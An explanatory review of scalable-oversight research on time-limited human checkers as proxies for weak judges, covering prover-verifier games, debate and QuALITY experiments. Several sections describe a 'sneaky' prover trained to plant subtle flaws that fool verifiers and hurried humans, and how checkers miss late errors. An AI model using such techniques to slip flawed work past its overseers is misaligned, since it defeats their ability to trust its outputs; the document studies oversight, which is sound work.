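# Time-limited human checking as a proxy for weak judges of AI outputs

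## Why human checkers are given deadlines

In experiments on AI oversight that use time-limited checking, researchers give people a deadline to judge whether an AI system's answer, such as a worked solution to a mathematics problem, is right. Most of these people could tell whether the answer was right with enough time. The deadline lets them stand in for a weak judge, a person or model that checks answers it could not reliably produce itself.

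The method belongs to scalable oversight, a field that aims to find procedures that "enable a weaker system to reliably supervise a stronger system" (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). The capability gap is the difference in skill or knowledge between the system that gives an answer and the judge that checks it. Checkability, usually called legibility when the judge is human, is how well a judge can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones using what the output shows. It depends partly on the format, the form that an answer and its support take, such as plain prose, highlighted steps or a diagram. Developers would like to know which formats, if any, let weak judges catch more mistakes, and giving a few dozen paid readers a time limit looks like an inexpensive way to find out.

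### Known answers and judges who lack them

AI systems can now produce work faster than qualified people can read it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A mathematician who read one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to finish, and few people could do that reading. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about its attempts at ten research-level problems earlier in the year, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

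An experiment on weak judges needs problems whose answers somebody knows but which the judges could not solve themselves. A professional mathematician checking school arithmetic can solve each problem herself and compare answers. She will score close to 100% whether the solution is clear or messy, so the experimenter doesn't learn how someone who couldn't solve the problem would have done. If she instead checks a proof at the edge of what anyone understands, she is a weak judge, but the experimenter has no answer key to mark her work against.

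The standard compromise is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenter picks a task that an AI model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts do the judging without expert help, and experts mark the result at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They simplified it further by taking multiple-choice questions from existing datasets and using the published answers in place of experts. This makes the experiment much easier to run but limits it to questions with clear answers.

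### Less skill, less information, less time

Once there is an answer key, the experimenter still has to make sure the judge is worse than the key. A judge can lack skill, information or time. Suppose someone has to decide whether a used car is sound. A buyer who knows nothing about cars may inspect it all afternoon and still miss a failing gearbox, because he lacks the skill. A mechanic who sees only the seller's photographs has the skill but lacks information. If the same mechanic can inspect the car, but only for the two minutes before the auction starts, she lacks time.

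Experimenters have used all of these. Bowman and colleagues tested people who lacked skill at the task, using MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Working alone, their participants answered 57% correctly, against a published estimate of 90% for experts. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used smaller language models as the less skilled judges, on a large scale.

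Kenton and colleagues also criticized earlier experiments for making the judge weak by withholding information. In those experiments, two AI debaters argued over a question about a story, and the judge could see only short quotations from it. Future systems will probably also outdo people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so Kenton and colleagues argued that the gap in an experiment should ideally come from differences in several capabilities. The criticism is fair, and it applies almost as strongly to deadlines, because a mathematician given only 45 seconds still has all her mathematical knowledge.

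The case for deadlines rests on the fact that some checking is hard only because it takes a long time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) distinguished dense technical text, which takes expert knowledge to judge, from long text in which a reader could find the answer given enough time. They studied the long text. A time limit reproduces the difficulty of long text fairly directly, but it is only a proxy for the difficulty of technical text, and how good a proxy needs to be tested.

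The categories also overlap. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with stories of about 5,000 words, which ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A participant reading at a normal pace therefore sees only a sixth to a third of the story before answering, so the time limit mostly restricts information. With a short mathematics solution, a checker can read all of it within the limit but still run out of time while working through the steps.

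### What makes a clock attractive

A time budget is the longest time a checker may spend on one item before having to answer. Setting one is free, and the experimenter can recruit ordinary capable adults and use a dataset that already has answers, without having to find people who lack specific knowledge. It is also easy to collect an untimed reference, in which comparable checkers judge the same items with no deadline. When judges are limited by skill instead of time, the corresponding reference requires hiring experts. The 90% figure for MMLU was only a hypothesis about what a committee of experts would score.

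Experimenters can also adjust a time limit precisely, which they can't do with people's knowledge. Repeating a test at several limits shows how accuracy changes with time. Experimenters can also fit the limit to the task. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) first timed a group of pilot judges. Three quarters of the better judges' responses took no more than 101 seconds after a first reading of the arguments, and no more than 195 seconds once they could see the story. The researchers added the two figures and set a limit of five minutes. They wanted judges to have adequate time even on the harder questions, so a deadline in a published experiment doesn't necessarily mean that judges were rushed.

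Deadlines also help researchers avoid a ceiling effect. If every checker gets nearly everything right, no format can look better than another, so a deadline is used to lower able people's accuracy enough for differences to show. In the story task of Bowman and colleagues, four participants working alone under the limit averaged 49%, and pooling their answers by a confidence-weighted vote gave 50%. The best published figure for a human team without a limit was 93.5%. But a fifth participant scored 89% under the same limit. The researchers believed this person was an unusually gifted speed-reader and excluded the results because the design required judges with limited ability. The exclusion was reasonable, but the score shows that the same deadline can weaken some checkers much more than others.

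Finally, real reviewers are short of time. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that they expect human oversight to remain expensive, and one obvious way to save money is to spend fewer minutes on each item. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, list the limits of human thinking under time pressure as one source of the mistaken judgements that AI systems learn in training. On this view, hurried checking is worth studying whatever it reveals about weak judges. Timed experiments still differ from real review, however. A reviewer at work can usually set a hard case aside and come back to it, and Parrish and colleagues conceded that their 90-second limit made the single-turn task more artificial than they would have liked.

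### Counting what checkers accept

When checkers judge solutions correct or incorrect, two rates describe their accuracy. The correct acceptance rate is the share of correct outputs that they judge correct. The false acceptance rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of incorrect outputs that they judge correct. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports the OpenAI experiment with a 45-second limit, defines checkability using two corresponding properties. Completeness requires that a helpful system give correct solutions and that the judge accept them. Soundness requires the judge to reject every incorrect solution, including those that a system has written to deceive.

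Overall accuracy mixes the two rates. On a balanced set, one with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, the relation is simple:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (correct acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or flips a coin accepts correct and incorrect items at the same rate, so the difference is zero and accuracy is 50%, the chance level. Over 100 items, a guesser will regularly score anywhere from 40% to 60% by luck. The chance level depends on the task. The story questions of Bowman and colleagues had four options each, so 49% there is well above the 25% expected from guessing. On a balanced correct-or-incorrect task, 49% would mean that the checkers had learned nothing from the solutions.

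The formula uses only the difference between the rates, so very different checkers can get the same mark. The three imaginary checkers below each judge 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions.

| Checker | Accepts, of 50 correct | Accepts, of 50 incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 (80%) | 15 (30%) | 75% |
| Ben | 49 (98%) | 24 (48%) | 75% |
| Carl | 50 (100%) | 50 (100%) | 50% |

Ana and Ben are both 75% accurate, but Ben tends to say "correct" and passes nearly half of the bad solutions. This tendency would make him look more accurate outside the laboratory, where most outputs may be fine. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, Ben would be right about 957 times and Ana about 795 times, but Ben would pass 24 of the wrong outputs and Ana 15. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of them an organisation should prefer, because that depends on how much harm a missed error does compared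 with Ana's 190 needless rejections.

Kirchner and colleagues warned their checkers that "you might not have time to read or assess everything" and told them to guess from what they had read when time ran out. A checker who is halfway through a solution and has found no errors has some reason to guess "correct". If many checkers reason this way, a shorter time limit will increase false acceptances and leave correct acceptances roughly unchanged.

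Human checkers can become less accurate on unsafe outputs while becoming more accurate on safe ones, at least when something other than a deadline affects their judgment. Shi and colleagues asked people to judge whether plans for an AI agent were safe, with and without AI assistance. Without assistance, people judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. With it, they judged 81.2% correctly under one method and 84.9% under another, while their accuracy on the safe plans rose. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not have caused the change. Still, an average over safe and unsafe plans would hide the fact that people approved more of the unsafe ones.

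### The proxy assumption

Using hurried people as a proxy for weak judges requires at least one of two assumptions. The weaker assumption is that if one format works better than another for capable checkers under a deadline, it also works better for unhurried checkers who are less capable than the AI they are judging. The stronger assumption is that the deadline makes capable checkers accept and reject the same items that weak judges would. If that is true in every format, both groups have the same average accuracy in each one, so the formats rank the same way for both. But the formats could also rank the same way if the two groups made different errors, so the weaker assumption doesn't imply the stronger one.

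Two checkers can have the same false acceptance rate without accepting any of the same incorrect solutions. In a hypothetical set of 20 incorrect solutions, ten apply a wrong principle in the first line but calculate correctly from there, and the other ten start correctly but contain an arithmetic mistake near the end. A mathematician with 20 seconds per solution rejects the first ten but accepts the others because there is no time to reach the late mistakes. A shopkeeper with a whole evening redoes all the arithmetic and rejects the second ten, but accepts the first ten because nothing gives the shopkeeper grounds to doubt the principles. Both have a false acceptance rate of 50%.

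Suppose both checkers now see the same solutions as numbered steps. The mathematician reads faster and gets far enough to catch five of the late slips. The shopkeeper sees the opening claim on its own and becomes suspicious of five of the wrong principles. Both false acceptance rates fall to 25%. An experimenter who tested only the mathematician would conclude that numbered steps work better than prose, and this would also be true for the shopkeeper, even though the two checkers still have no mistakes in common.

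How much this matters depends on what the experimenter wants. An experimenter who is choosing a format needs to know only how the formats rank, but one who wants to predict which bad answers will get past a weak judge needs to know what errors that judge makes. The errors also matter when training a model on the judge's approval, because training rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts. A model trained to get past the mathematician would learn to hide its mistakes near the end, where the shopkeeper would catch them.

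The ranking can also fail. If each solution comes with an extra page explaining when the principle applies, the shopkeeper begins to catch wrong principles. The mathematician doesn't need the page, and reading it uses up her 20 seconds. A format that helps the weak judge therefore looks harmful in the timed test. Any format that works by giving people more to read runs this risk, so the ranking assumption is safest for formats that contain the same material and differ only in layout.

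Average scores cannot show whether hurried able checkers make the same errors as unhurried weaker ones. To test that assumption, an experimenter has to bring both groups to the same average accuracy and compare which items each gets wrong. Results from a different pair of judges suggest that groups with similar averages can err on very different items. On 3,957 safety-related items, Shi and colleagues found that small committees of people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. If their errors had overlapped as much as those averages allow, only one of the two would have been right on 2.8% of the items, but the actual share was 28.2%.

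## The 45-second test of mathematics solutions

Kirchner and colleagues trained a large language model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, then tested whether people in a hurry could also check those solutions more accurately. The problems came from GSM, a set of grade-school word problems that most adults can solve in a few minutes. The researchers ran two human experiments of very different quality and reported results from both in a single sentence of the abstract.

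### Training a model against a small checker

The training uses two models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores each solution on how likely its answer is to be right. In the main setup, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's first and longest stage of training. Before the game began, the researchers lightly trained both models on mathematics text, including human-written proofs. They also added 100,000 synthetic examples from ChatGPT to the problem set, and split the set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem.

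In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to score solutions with the right final answer above solutions to the same problem with a wrong one. They then freeze the verifier and train the prover by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to write the kinds that earned more. A prompt randomly assigns the prover one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, the prompt asks for "a subtle flaw that changes the solution", and the prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

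The researchers then add the solutions from both roles to the training examples for the next round's verifier, which learns to reject the tricks that worked on the previous one. Both models restart from their initial weights each round, so the rounds differ only in the verifier's training examples. The researchers ended a round once the sneaky role's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful role's correct ones.

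The reward depends on V′, a solution's verifier score minus the average score of all the solutions the prover wrote for that problem in that role:

- If V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution fits the role.

The table applies this rule to four invented solutions with an average score of 0.5.

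| Solution | Final answer | Verifier score | V′ | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | right | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | right | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| D | wrong | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

Solution C has the right answer, but the helpful prover still loses a full point for it because the verifier rated it less convincing than average. This penalty pushes the prover towards writing that can be checked. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, and training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles quickly settled into different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking any mathematics.

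The paper also proves a theorem linking the game to completeness and soundness, the two halves of its definition of checkability. The theorem assumes a prover that can write any text, and the reward used in practice differs from the one in the proof, so the evidence for the method is experimental. Part of the evidence is that the verifiers became harder to fool, as separate attackers trained against them generally needed more training to find a weakness in later rounds. Training became unstable and produced bad solutions when the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped improving from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem.

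For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model with a reward that depended only on a program's check of its final answer against the key. This model got much better at the problems. Its solutions also grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, they became largely unintelligible while still ending in the right answer. By 8,000 steps, they were reaching the maximum length.

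### The main experiment

The main human test used 75 contractors. The researchers dropped four of them because their results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The data contain 15,983 judgments, an average of 213 per person if the total includes those four and 225 if it does not. At 45 seconds each, that is less than three hours of checking per person. The researchers capped each person's work at four hours to limit learning and fatigue. The contractors received no feedback on their accuracy, and their pay depended on completing the work, so they had no financial reason to use all 45 seconds.

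Contractors judged solutions to GSM test problems from the starting model, from the correctness-only model after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, and from the helpful prover at the end of each round. The researchers took up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem from each source, shuffled them, and gave each contractor a balanced mix from each source. After pressing "Start", the contractor saw the question and solution together and had to click "True" or "False" before time ran out, guessing if necessary from what they had read. The researchers instructed contractors not to use scratch paper, calculators, ChatGPT or the internet, to be lenient about language, and to judge the validity of the whole solution.

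That last instruction doesn't quite match the answer key, which counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, includes an example in which Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times as old. The starting model's solution computes Shawna's age as 3² = 9, which is right only because Aliya happens to be 3. A strict checker could follow the instructions, reject that step, and still lower the accuracy score. The mismatch probably matters most for the correctness-only model, whose late solutions often reached the right answer through text that nobody could follow.

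The choice of problems may also explain some of the fall in human accuracy. In each round, the researchers excluded about a third of the problems because 128 attempts had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions. If they did this separately for each model, a stronger model's solutions would have come from harder problems, since it would no longer fail on the easy ones. Kirchner and colleagues did find that the fall was steepest on questions the model could not reliably solve.

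### What the hurried checkers achieved

Kirchner and colleagues plot accuracy and checking times but don't print the values. They report that contractors could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions written by the starting model. Accuracy and speed both "deteriorated noticeably" on solutions from the correctness-only model. With the helpful prover, both improved over successive rounds. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems.

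OpenAI also reports in its summary that people made "nearly twice as many errors" on the highly optimized solutions as on the less optimized ones. That ratio doesn't determine the error rates, which could have risen from 5% to almost 10% or from 25% to almost 50%. Unless people did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, their error rate on the less optimized solutions was at most about 25%.

The plots probably understate how much longer the correctness-only solutions took to check, because they show the mean time that contractors took to label a solution *correctly*. If a solution takes 90 seconds to check, the contractor has to guess at around 45 seconds. A right guess is counted as about 45 seconds, and a wrong guess is left out of the mean.

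Kirchner and colleagues don't report the false acceptance rate separately. None of the incorrect solutions in the main experiment came from a prover in the sneaky role, so their mistakes were unintentional. The experiment is reasonably good evidence that checkability training preserved hurried people's accuracy on such mistakes, but it didn't test their accuracy on deliberate ones.

### The sneaky solutions and the pilot

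The evidence on deliberate mistakes comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Over about a month, they judged the sneaky solutions from each training round in order, and they got worse as the rounds went on. The abstract's claim that human accuracy on sneaky solutions falls as training proceeds is based on this pilot. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed" and suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data.

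The contractors judged later rounds in later weeks, so the design can't separate changes in the solutions from changes in the contractors. If the contractors were tiring or had stopped caring, their accuracy would have fallen even if the solutions had stayed the same. If they were learning to spot tricks, the true effect of training was larger than the plot shows. They may also have slowly become readier to click "True". Most sneaky solutions are wrong by design, so accuracy on them is close to one minus the false acceptance rate, and this habit would have lowered it as if the flaws had become subtler.

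Other evidence also suggests that the flaws became subtler. The researchers had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions for validity. The worst portion of each solution was rated very poor in every round, while the average rating rose, as one would expect if solutions full of blunders gave way to solutions with a single bad step. OpenAI's examples fit this pattern. A sneaky solution from round 1 contains the error 5 × 9 = 36, which a reader can catch without looking at the question. One from round 3 gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15. The arithmetic is correct, so to catch the error the reader has to remember that she is three times as old in the question, not five.

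So the flaws probably became harder to spot. It is plausible that hurried people missed more of them, but the pilot is weak evidence for this. Randomising the order of the rounds, as the main experiment did, would have fixed the worst of the problem.

The only human results for a simpler kind of training, in which the prover has no roles and the verifier's score is the whole reward, also come from the pilot. Human accuracy on those solutions didn't change significantly between rounds. This result isn't comparable enough with the gain seen in role-based training to show that the helpful and sneaky roles make solutions easier for people to check, because the gain appeared in a test of 75 people with a 45-second limit, while the pilot gave ten people a minute each.

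### How much text fits into 45 seconds

The main experiment used the same time limit for everyone and had no untimed comparison. Since the correctness-only model wrote longer and longer solutions, its readers may have done worse because they ran out of time before reaching the mistakes.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average, with most people between 175 and 300. At these speeds, the average adult reads about 179 words in 45 seconds, and most people read between 131 and 225. People who read English as a second language are slower.

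Checking also differs from ordinary reading. Brysbaert describes old speed tests in which students had to find one word that spoiled the sense of a paragraph, which is similar to looking for a mistake. On very easy text, students managed about 309 words per minute, or 232 words in 45 seconds. On college-level text in the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, they managed 154 words per minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978, or 116 and 98 words in 45 seconds. GSM problems use easy language, which suggests the 232-word figure, but they are full of numbers. De Chambrier, Pedrotti and colleagues (2023) tracked the eye movements of adults reading aloud and found numerals harder to read than words of the same length.

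Kirchner and colleagues print one example of the task as a contractor saw it. The question, about the combined weight of five animals in a container, and its solution come to roughly 270 words and numbers. Reading them once takes 68 seconds at 238 words per minute and 54 seconds at 300, so even a fast reader would run out of time before checking anything. A sensible contractor would skim, which is easy here because the solution lists the same weights several times and adds them up one by one. The example shows that some solutions were too long to read within the limit at a normal pace, let alone verify, but it doesn't show how long the typical solution was.

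A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a checker reads 238 words per minute, accepts every correct solution, and accepts an incorrect one unless she notices the error. The error is equally likely to be anywhere in the text. Then, on a balanced set:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × (share of text read) × (chance of noticing an error she reads)

| Text | Share read in 45 seconds | Chance of noticing an error she reads | Accuracy at 45 seconds | Accuracy with no deadline |
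|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 words, clear | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 200 words, clear | 89% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 400 words, clear | 45% | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| 178 words, confusing | 100% | 40% | 70% | 70% |

Adding 22 words to a solution that just fits the time limit doubles the checker's errors, from 5% to 10%, although the writing is equally clear. OpenAI reported about the same ratio. The last two rows show a bigger problem with using a single deadline. A long, clear solution and a short, confusing one both score 70% at 45 seconds, but only the long one improves when the checker has more time. A second, longer limit would have distinguished them and might have changed which format came out ahead.

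The experiment measured more than length. The researchers described the correctness-only solutions at 7,000 steps as becoming unintelligible, which extra time wouldn't fix. The result at 3,000 steps is harder to interpret. When a solution works out the answer in several ways, an unhurried checker can compare them, which ought to help, but someone with 45 seconds just has more to read. The drop in accuracy at that stage could be mostly due to length.

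OpenAI's examples of the helpful prover also count against length as the only explanation. For the question about Shawna's father, the starting model's solution has about 20 words, the one from round 1 about 95, and the one from round 5 about 75. Checkability training lengthened the solution by adding steps that the original skipped. All three versions fit easily into 45 seconds, so the extra length would have made little difference to the contractors here. The training may have produced a style that is complete but still short enough to check within the time limit. If so, its advantage over correctness-only training would partly depend on the limit the experimenter chose.

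Kirchner and colleagues describe accuracy under a time limit as "only one of many ways to measure human legibility" and call for more extensive human studies. They also note that they used a single, fairly easy dataset with quite standardised solutions, and that their method needs problems with known answers and justifications that people can put into words. Harder problems usually have longer solutions, so a fixed 45-second limit would be even more of a reading test for them.

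### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was easier to check than the correctness-only model but solved fewer problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of performance a legibility tax. They take the idea from Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), which divides the extra burdens of making a system safe into lost performance, development expense and delay before release.

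According to OpenAI's summary, the helpful prover gained half as much accuracy as a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Together, these figures imply that the starting model's accuracy was around 40% and that the legibility tax was 20 percentage points.

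The size of the legibility tax is uncertain because, as Kirchner and colleagues note, they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, and they knew of no principled way to choose that point. A fairer comparison might use the most accurate version whose solutions people could still check, which depends on how much time they have. With a three-minute limit, people might be able to check the 3,000-step model's solutions perfectly well, and the tax would then look smaller.

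Kirchner and colleagues also thought the tax might be partly an artefact of using the same text as both the prover's working and its explanation to the reader. A person solving a problem fills a page with false starts and then writes a clean proof. They suggested training one model to solve problems however works best, and another to rewrite the result so that others can check it. This would also avoid putting pressure on the first model's working, which they worried could teach a model to hide its intentions.

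### A separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone and left it unchanged afterward. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's final answer and present it in a way that convinces a small verifier. In the sneaky role, it has to argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the right answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the rounds proceed much as before.

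The solver is sometimes wrong, and a faithful translator must then present a wrong answer. In these cases, Kim and Lee reverse the sign of the reward for above-average verifier scores, so that a very convincing version of a wrong answer lowers the translator's reward more than a slightly convincing one.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier, all much smaller than the models OpenAI had used. The accuracies on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

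| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game, as Kim and Lee reproduced it | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed, a result the design almost guarantees. The 22.3% loss of accuracy in the ordinary game is much larger than the loss OpenAI found, and Kim and Lee concede that it may have a different cause, since their version gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof.

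The table doesn't show whether the translated solutions were any easier for people to check, because Kim and Lee ran no human experiments. They report that the translator's text generally became more structured and shorter as the rounds progressed, and they print samples. Shorter text would almost certainly do well in a 45-second test, for the reason given in the reading-time calculation, so a repeat of that test would need an untimed condition to provide evidence about clarity.

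### Later work on legibility

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) also measured legibility without repeating the human test. They gave weak models the opening portions of stronger models' reasoning and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. Across 12 stronger models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The correlation was still −0.37 after controlling for length, which Kirchner and colleagues did not do in their human results. This makes it more plausible that capable models' reasoning can be hard to use for reasons other than its length, at least for readers that are language models. However, the correlation is weak, and finishing a solution is a different task from finding the mistake in one.

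*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) compared several training methods and also found that training for correctness alone gave the least legible reasoning. The AI-graded legibility score fell by an average of 2.1 points from a baseline above 90. AI developers now publish their own evidence of legibility, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they report whether a person could follow the reasoning, scored from 0 to 4 by an AI grader that researchers have calibrated against human ratings. A person can easily follow a sneaky solution and still believe it, so this score does not measure whether people can catch wrong solutions, which is the half of checkability that the pilot was meant to test.

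*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) comes closest to a new human test. Participants had three minutes per question to judge whether proposed answers to 16 mathematics questions were correct. They saw either the answer alone or the answer with the AI's explanation. Three minutes is enough to read about 700 words at Brysbaert's average rate, so length should matter much less than it did at 45 seconds. But the experiment doesn't replicate Kirchner and colleagues' study, because it tests the effect of showing an explanation, while they compared ways of training the model that writes the explanation.

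## Judging answers about long stories in one to five minutes

When the questions are about a 5,000-word story, a deadline mostly limits how much of the story the judge can read. Researchers at New York University tested deadlines from 45 seconds to five minutes on one collection of stories. Later experimenters used questions from the same collection and gave judges plenty of time, but hid the stories from them. The results depended a lot on how the experimenters weakened the judge.

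### Using hurried readers to find hard questions

In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a deadline to sort questions by difficulty. They wanted multiple-choice questions that people could answer only by understanding a long text, so they needed a way to identify questions that anyone could answer by searching for a phrase. They hired 22 writers, who read articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction stories, and wrote ten questions about each, with four possible answers per question.

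Five people then answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the article. After 40 seconds the article disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer, which is why later papers usually describe the limit as 45 seconds. An average reader reads only about 160 words in 40 seconds, so Pang and colleagues encouraged people to skim and to use the browser's search function. If at least three of the five got a question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which contains almost exactly half of the final dataset.

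Three or five people read each article in full, with no time limit, and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them about 50 to 60 minutes. Pang and colleagues used the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer as the answer key. They dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the original 7,620 questions.

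Both groups came from the same pool of 45 crowdworkers, all of whom had passed a reading test, so the people whose votes set the answer key were not chosen for greater skill than the people who failed the hard questions. For comparison, Pang and colleagues also had new readers answer 367 of the questions without a time limit. The majority vote of three of these readers matched the key on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Individual hurried readers averaged 48.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

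That average combines scores that rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, so the same 45 seconds produced a much weaker judge at the beginning of the project than at the end. Hurried readers had probably found better ways to search. Pang and colleagues also removed some poor performers, which would have raised later scores too. The questions were probably not getting easier, since writers earned a bonus for each sound question that most hurried readers got wrong.

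The change also affected which questions counted as hard. If each of the five hurried readers independently has a 39.5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three will fail about 69% of the time. At 58.4%, this falls to about 35%. A typical question was therefore about twice as likely to enter the hard subset if hurried readers saw it in the first round.

Hard questions didn't require much more of the text than easy ones. Careful readers thought an answer needed at least a third of the article 26.1% of the time for hard questions and 21.7% of the time for easy ones. Some questions may have been hard because one of the wrong options was tempting. The best language model that Pang and colleagues tested without the article answered 43.3% of all questions correctly but only 38.2% of the hard ones. Lack of reading time can't explain that difference, because the model had no article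 to search.

The dataset gave later researchers questions that people usually get wrong in 45 seconds but right in an hour. Some of these researchers used it to test how well people judge answers from a model trained on human approval.

### Ninety seconds with snippets and arguments

Sam Bowman, who led the New York University group, wrote on the AI Alignment Forum that the group was working towards sandwiching experiments in which reading time stood in for expertise. The group hoped to get reliable answers about a text of about 5,000 words without anyone spending the roughly 20 minutes needed to read it. It tested debate, in which two advocates argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The advocates would eventually be AI systems, but the group hired people for these experiments.

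In their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues reduced each question to the right answer and one wrong one. Fourteen writers who had read the stories argued for one answer or the other in at most 500 characters. They supported each argument with one to three quoted snippets of the story, each up to 250 characters long. The writers worked independently and did not respond to each other's arguments. When a judge chose the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned ten cents if it was right and fifty cents if it was wrong.

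The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had passed a reading test. They read the question and both options without a time limit, then had 90 seconds with the rest of the material and 30 more to settle on an answer. Each judge worked in three conditions at different times but never saw the same question twice:

- the story alone
- the story with the snippets for both answers
- the story with the snippets and the arguments

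Clicking on a snippet took the judge to that place in the story, so the snippets also served as bookmarks.

Parrish and colleagues show the overall accuracies in a chart and give exact figures for three groups of questions, divided by how the wrong option was chosen. Some wrong options had fooled at least three of the five hurried readers in the QuALITY test. Most careful readers had named others as the best distractor, meaning the most plausible wrong answer. In about half the questions, the wrong option met both criteria. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in every cell of the table.

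| Wrong option chosen because it | Story alone | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| was careful readers' best distractor only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy in every group. The average gain must have been roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, since about half the questions are in the last row. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy in every group, by 2 to 3 points on average, but Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. This fits a survey of 91 judges, in which those who said they had read the snippets were significantly more accurate when snippets were available, while those who said they had read the arguments did no better than those who had ignored them. Almost a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted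 the arguments and decided not to use them.

In each condition, judges finished most judgments before the 90-second deadline. The median time was 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. Judges who took longer on average were no more accurate.

The pay gave judges a reason to hurry. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for a right answer. A judge who spent 60 seconds on each question and got 65% right would make $24.60 an hour, while one who spent 90 seconds and got every question right would make $22. As long as more questions were available, judges could lose money by checking longer, even if it made them perfect. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who chose to spend about a minute than about people who were cut off at 90 seconds.

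### The pilot with three deadlines

Before the main experiment, Parrish and colleagues varied the time limit over three rounds with a separate group of 55 crowdworkers. Five workers judged each question.

| Round | 60 seconds | 90 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all questions | none | none |
| 2 | half | half | none |
| 3 | none | half | half |

They first raised the limit because several judges said that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments. This complaint was reasonable. Two arguments with an average number of snippets, all at maximum length, come to about 2,200 characters, or around 370 words. An average reader needs just over 90 seconds to read that, without looking at the story.

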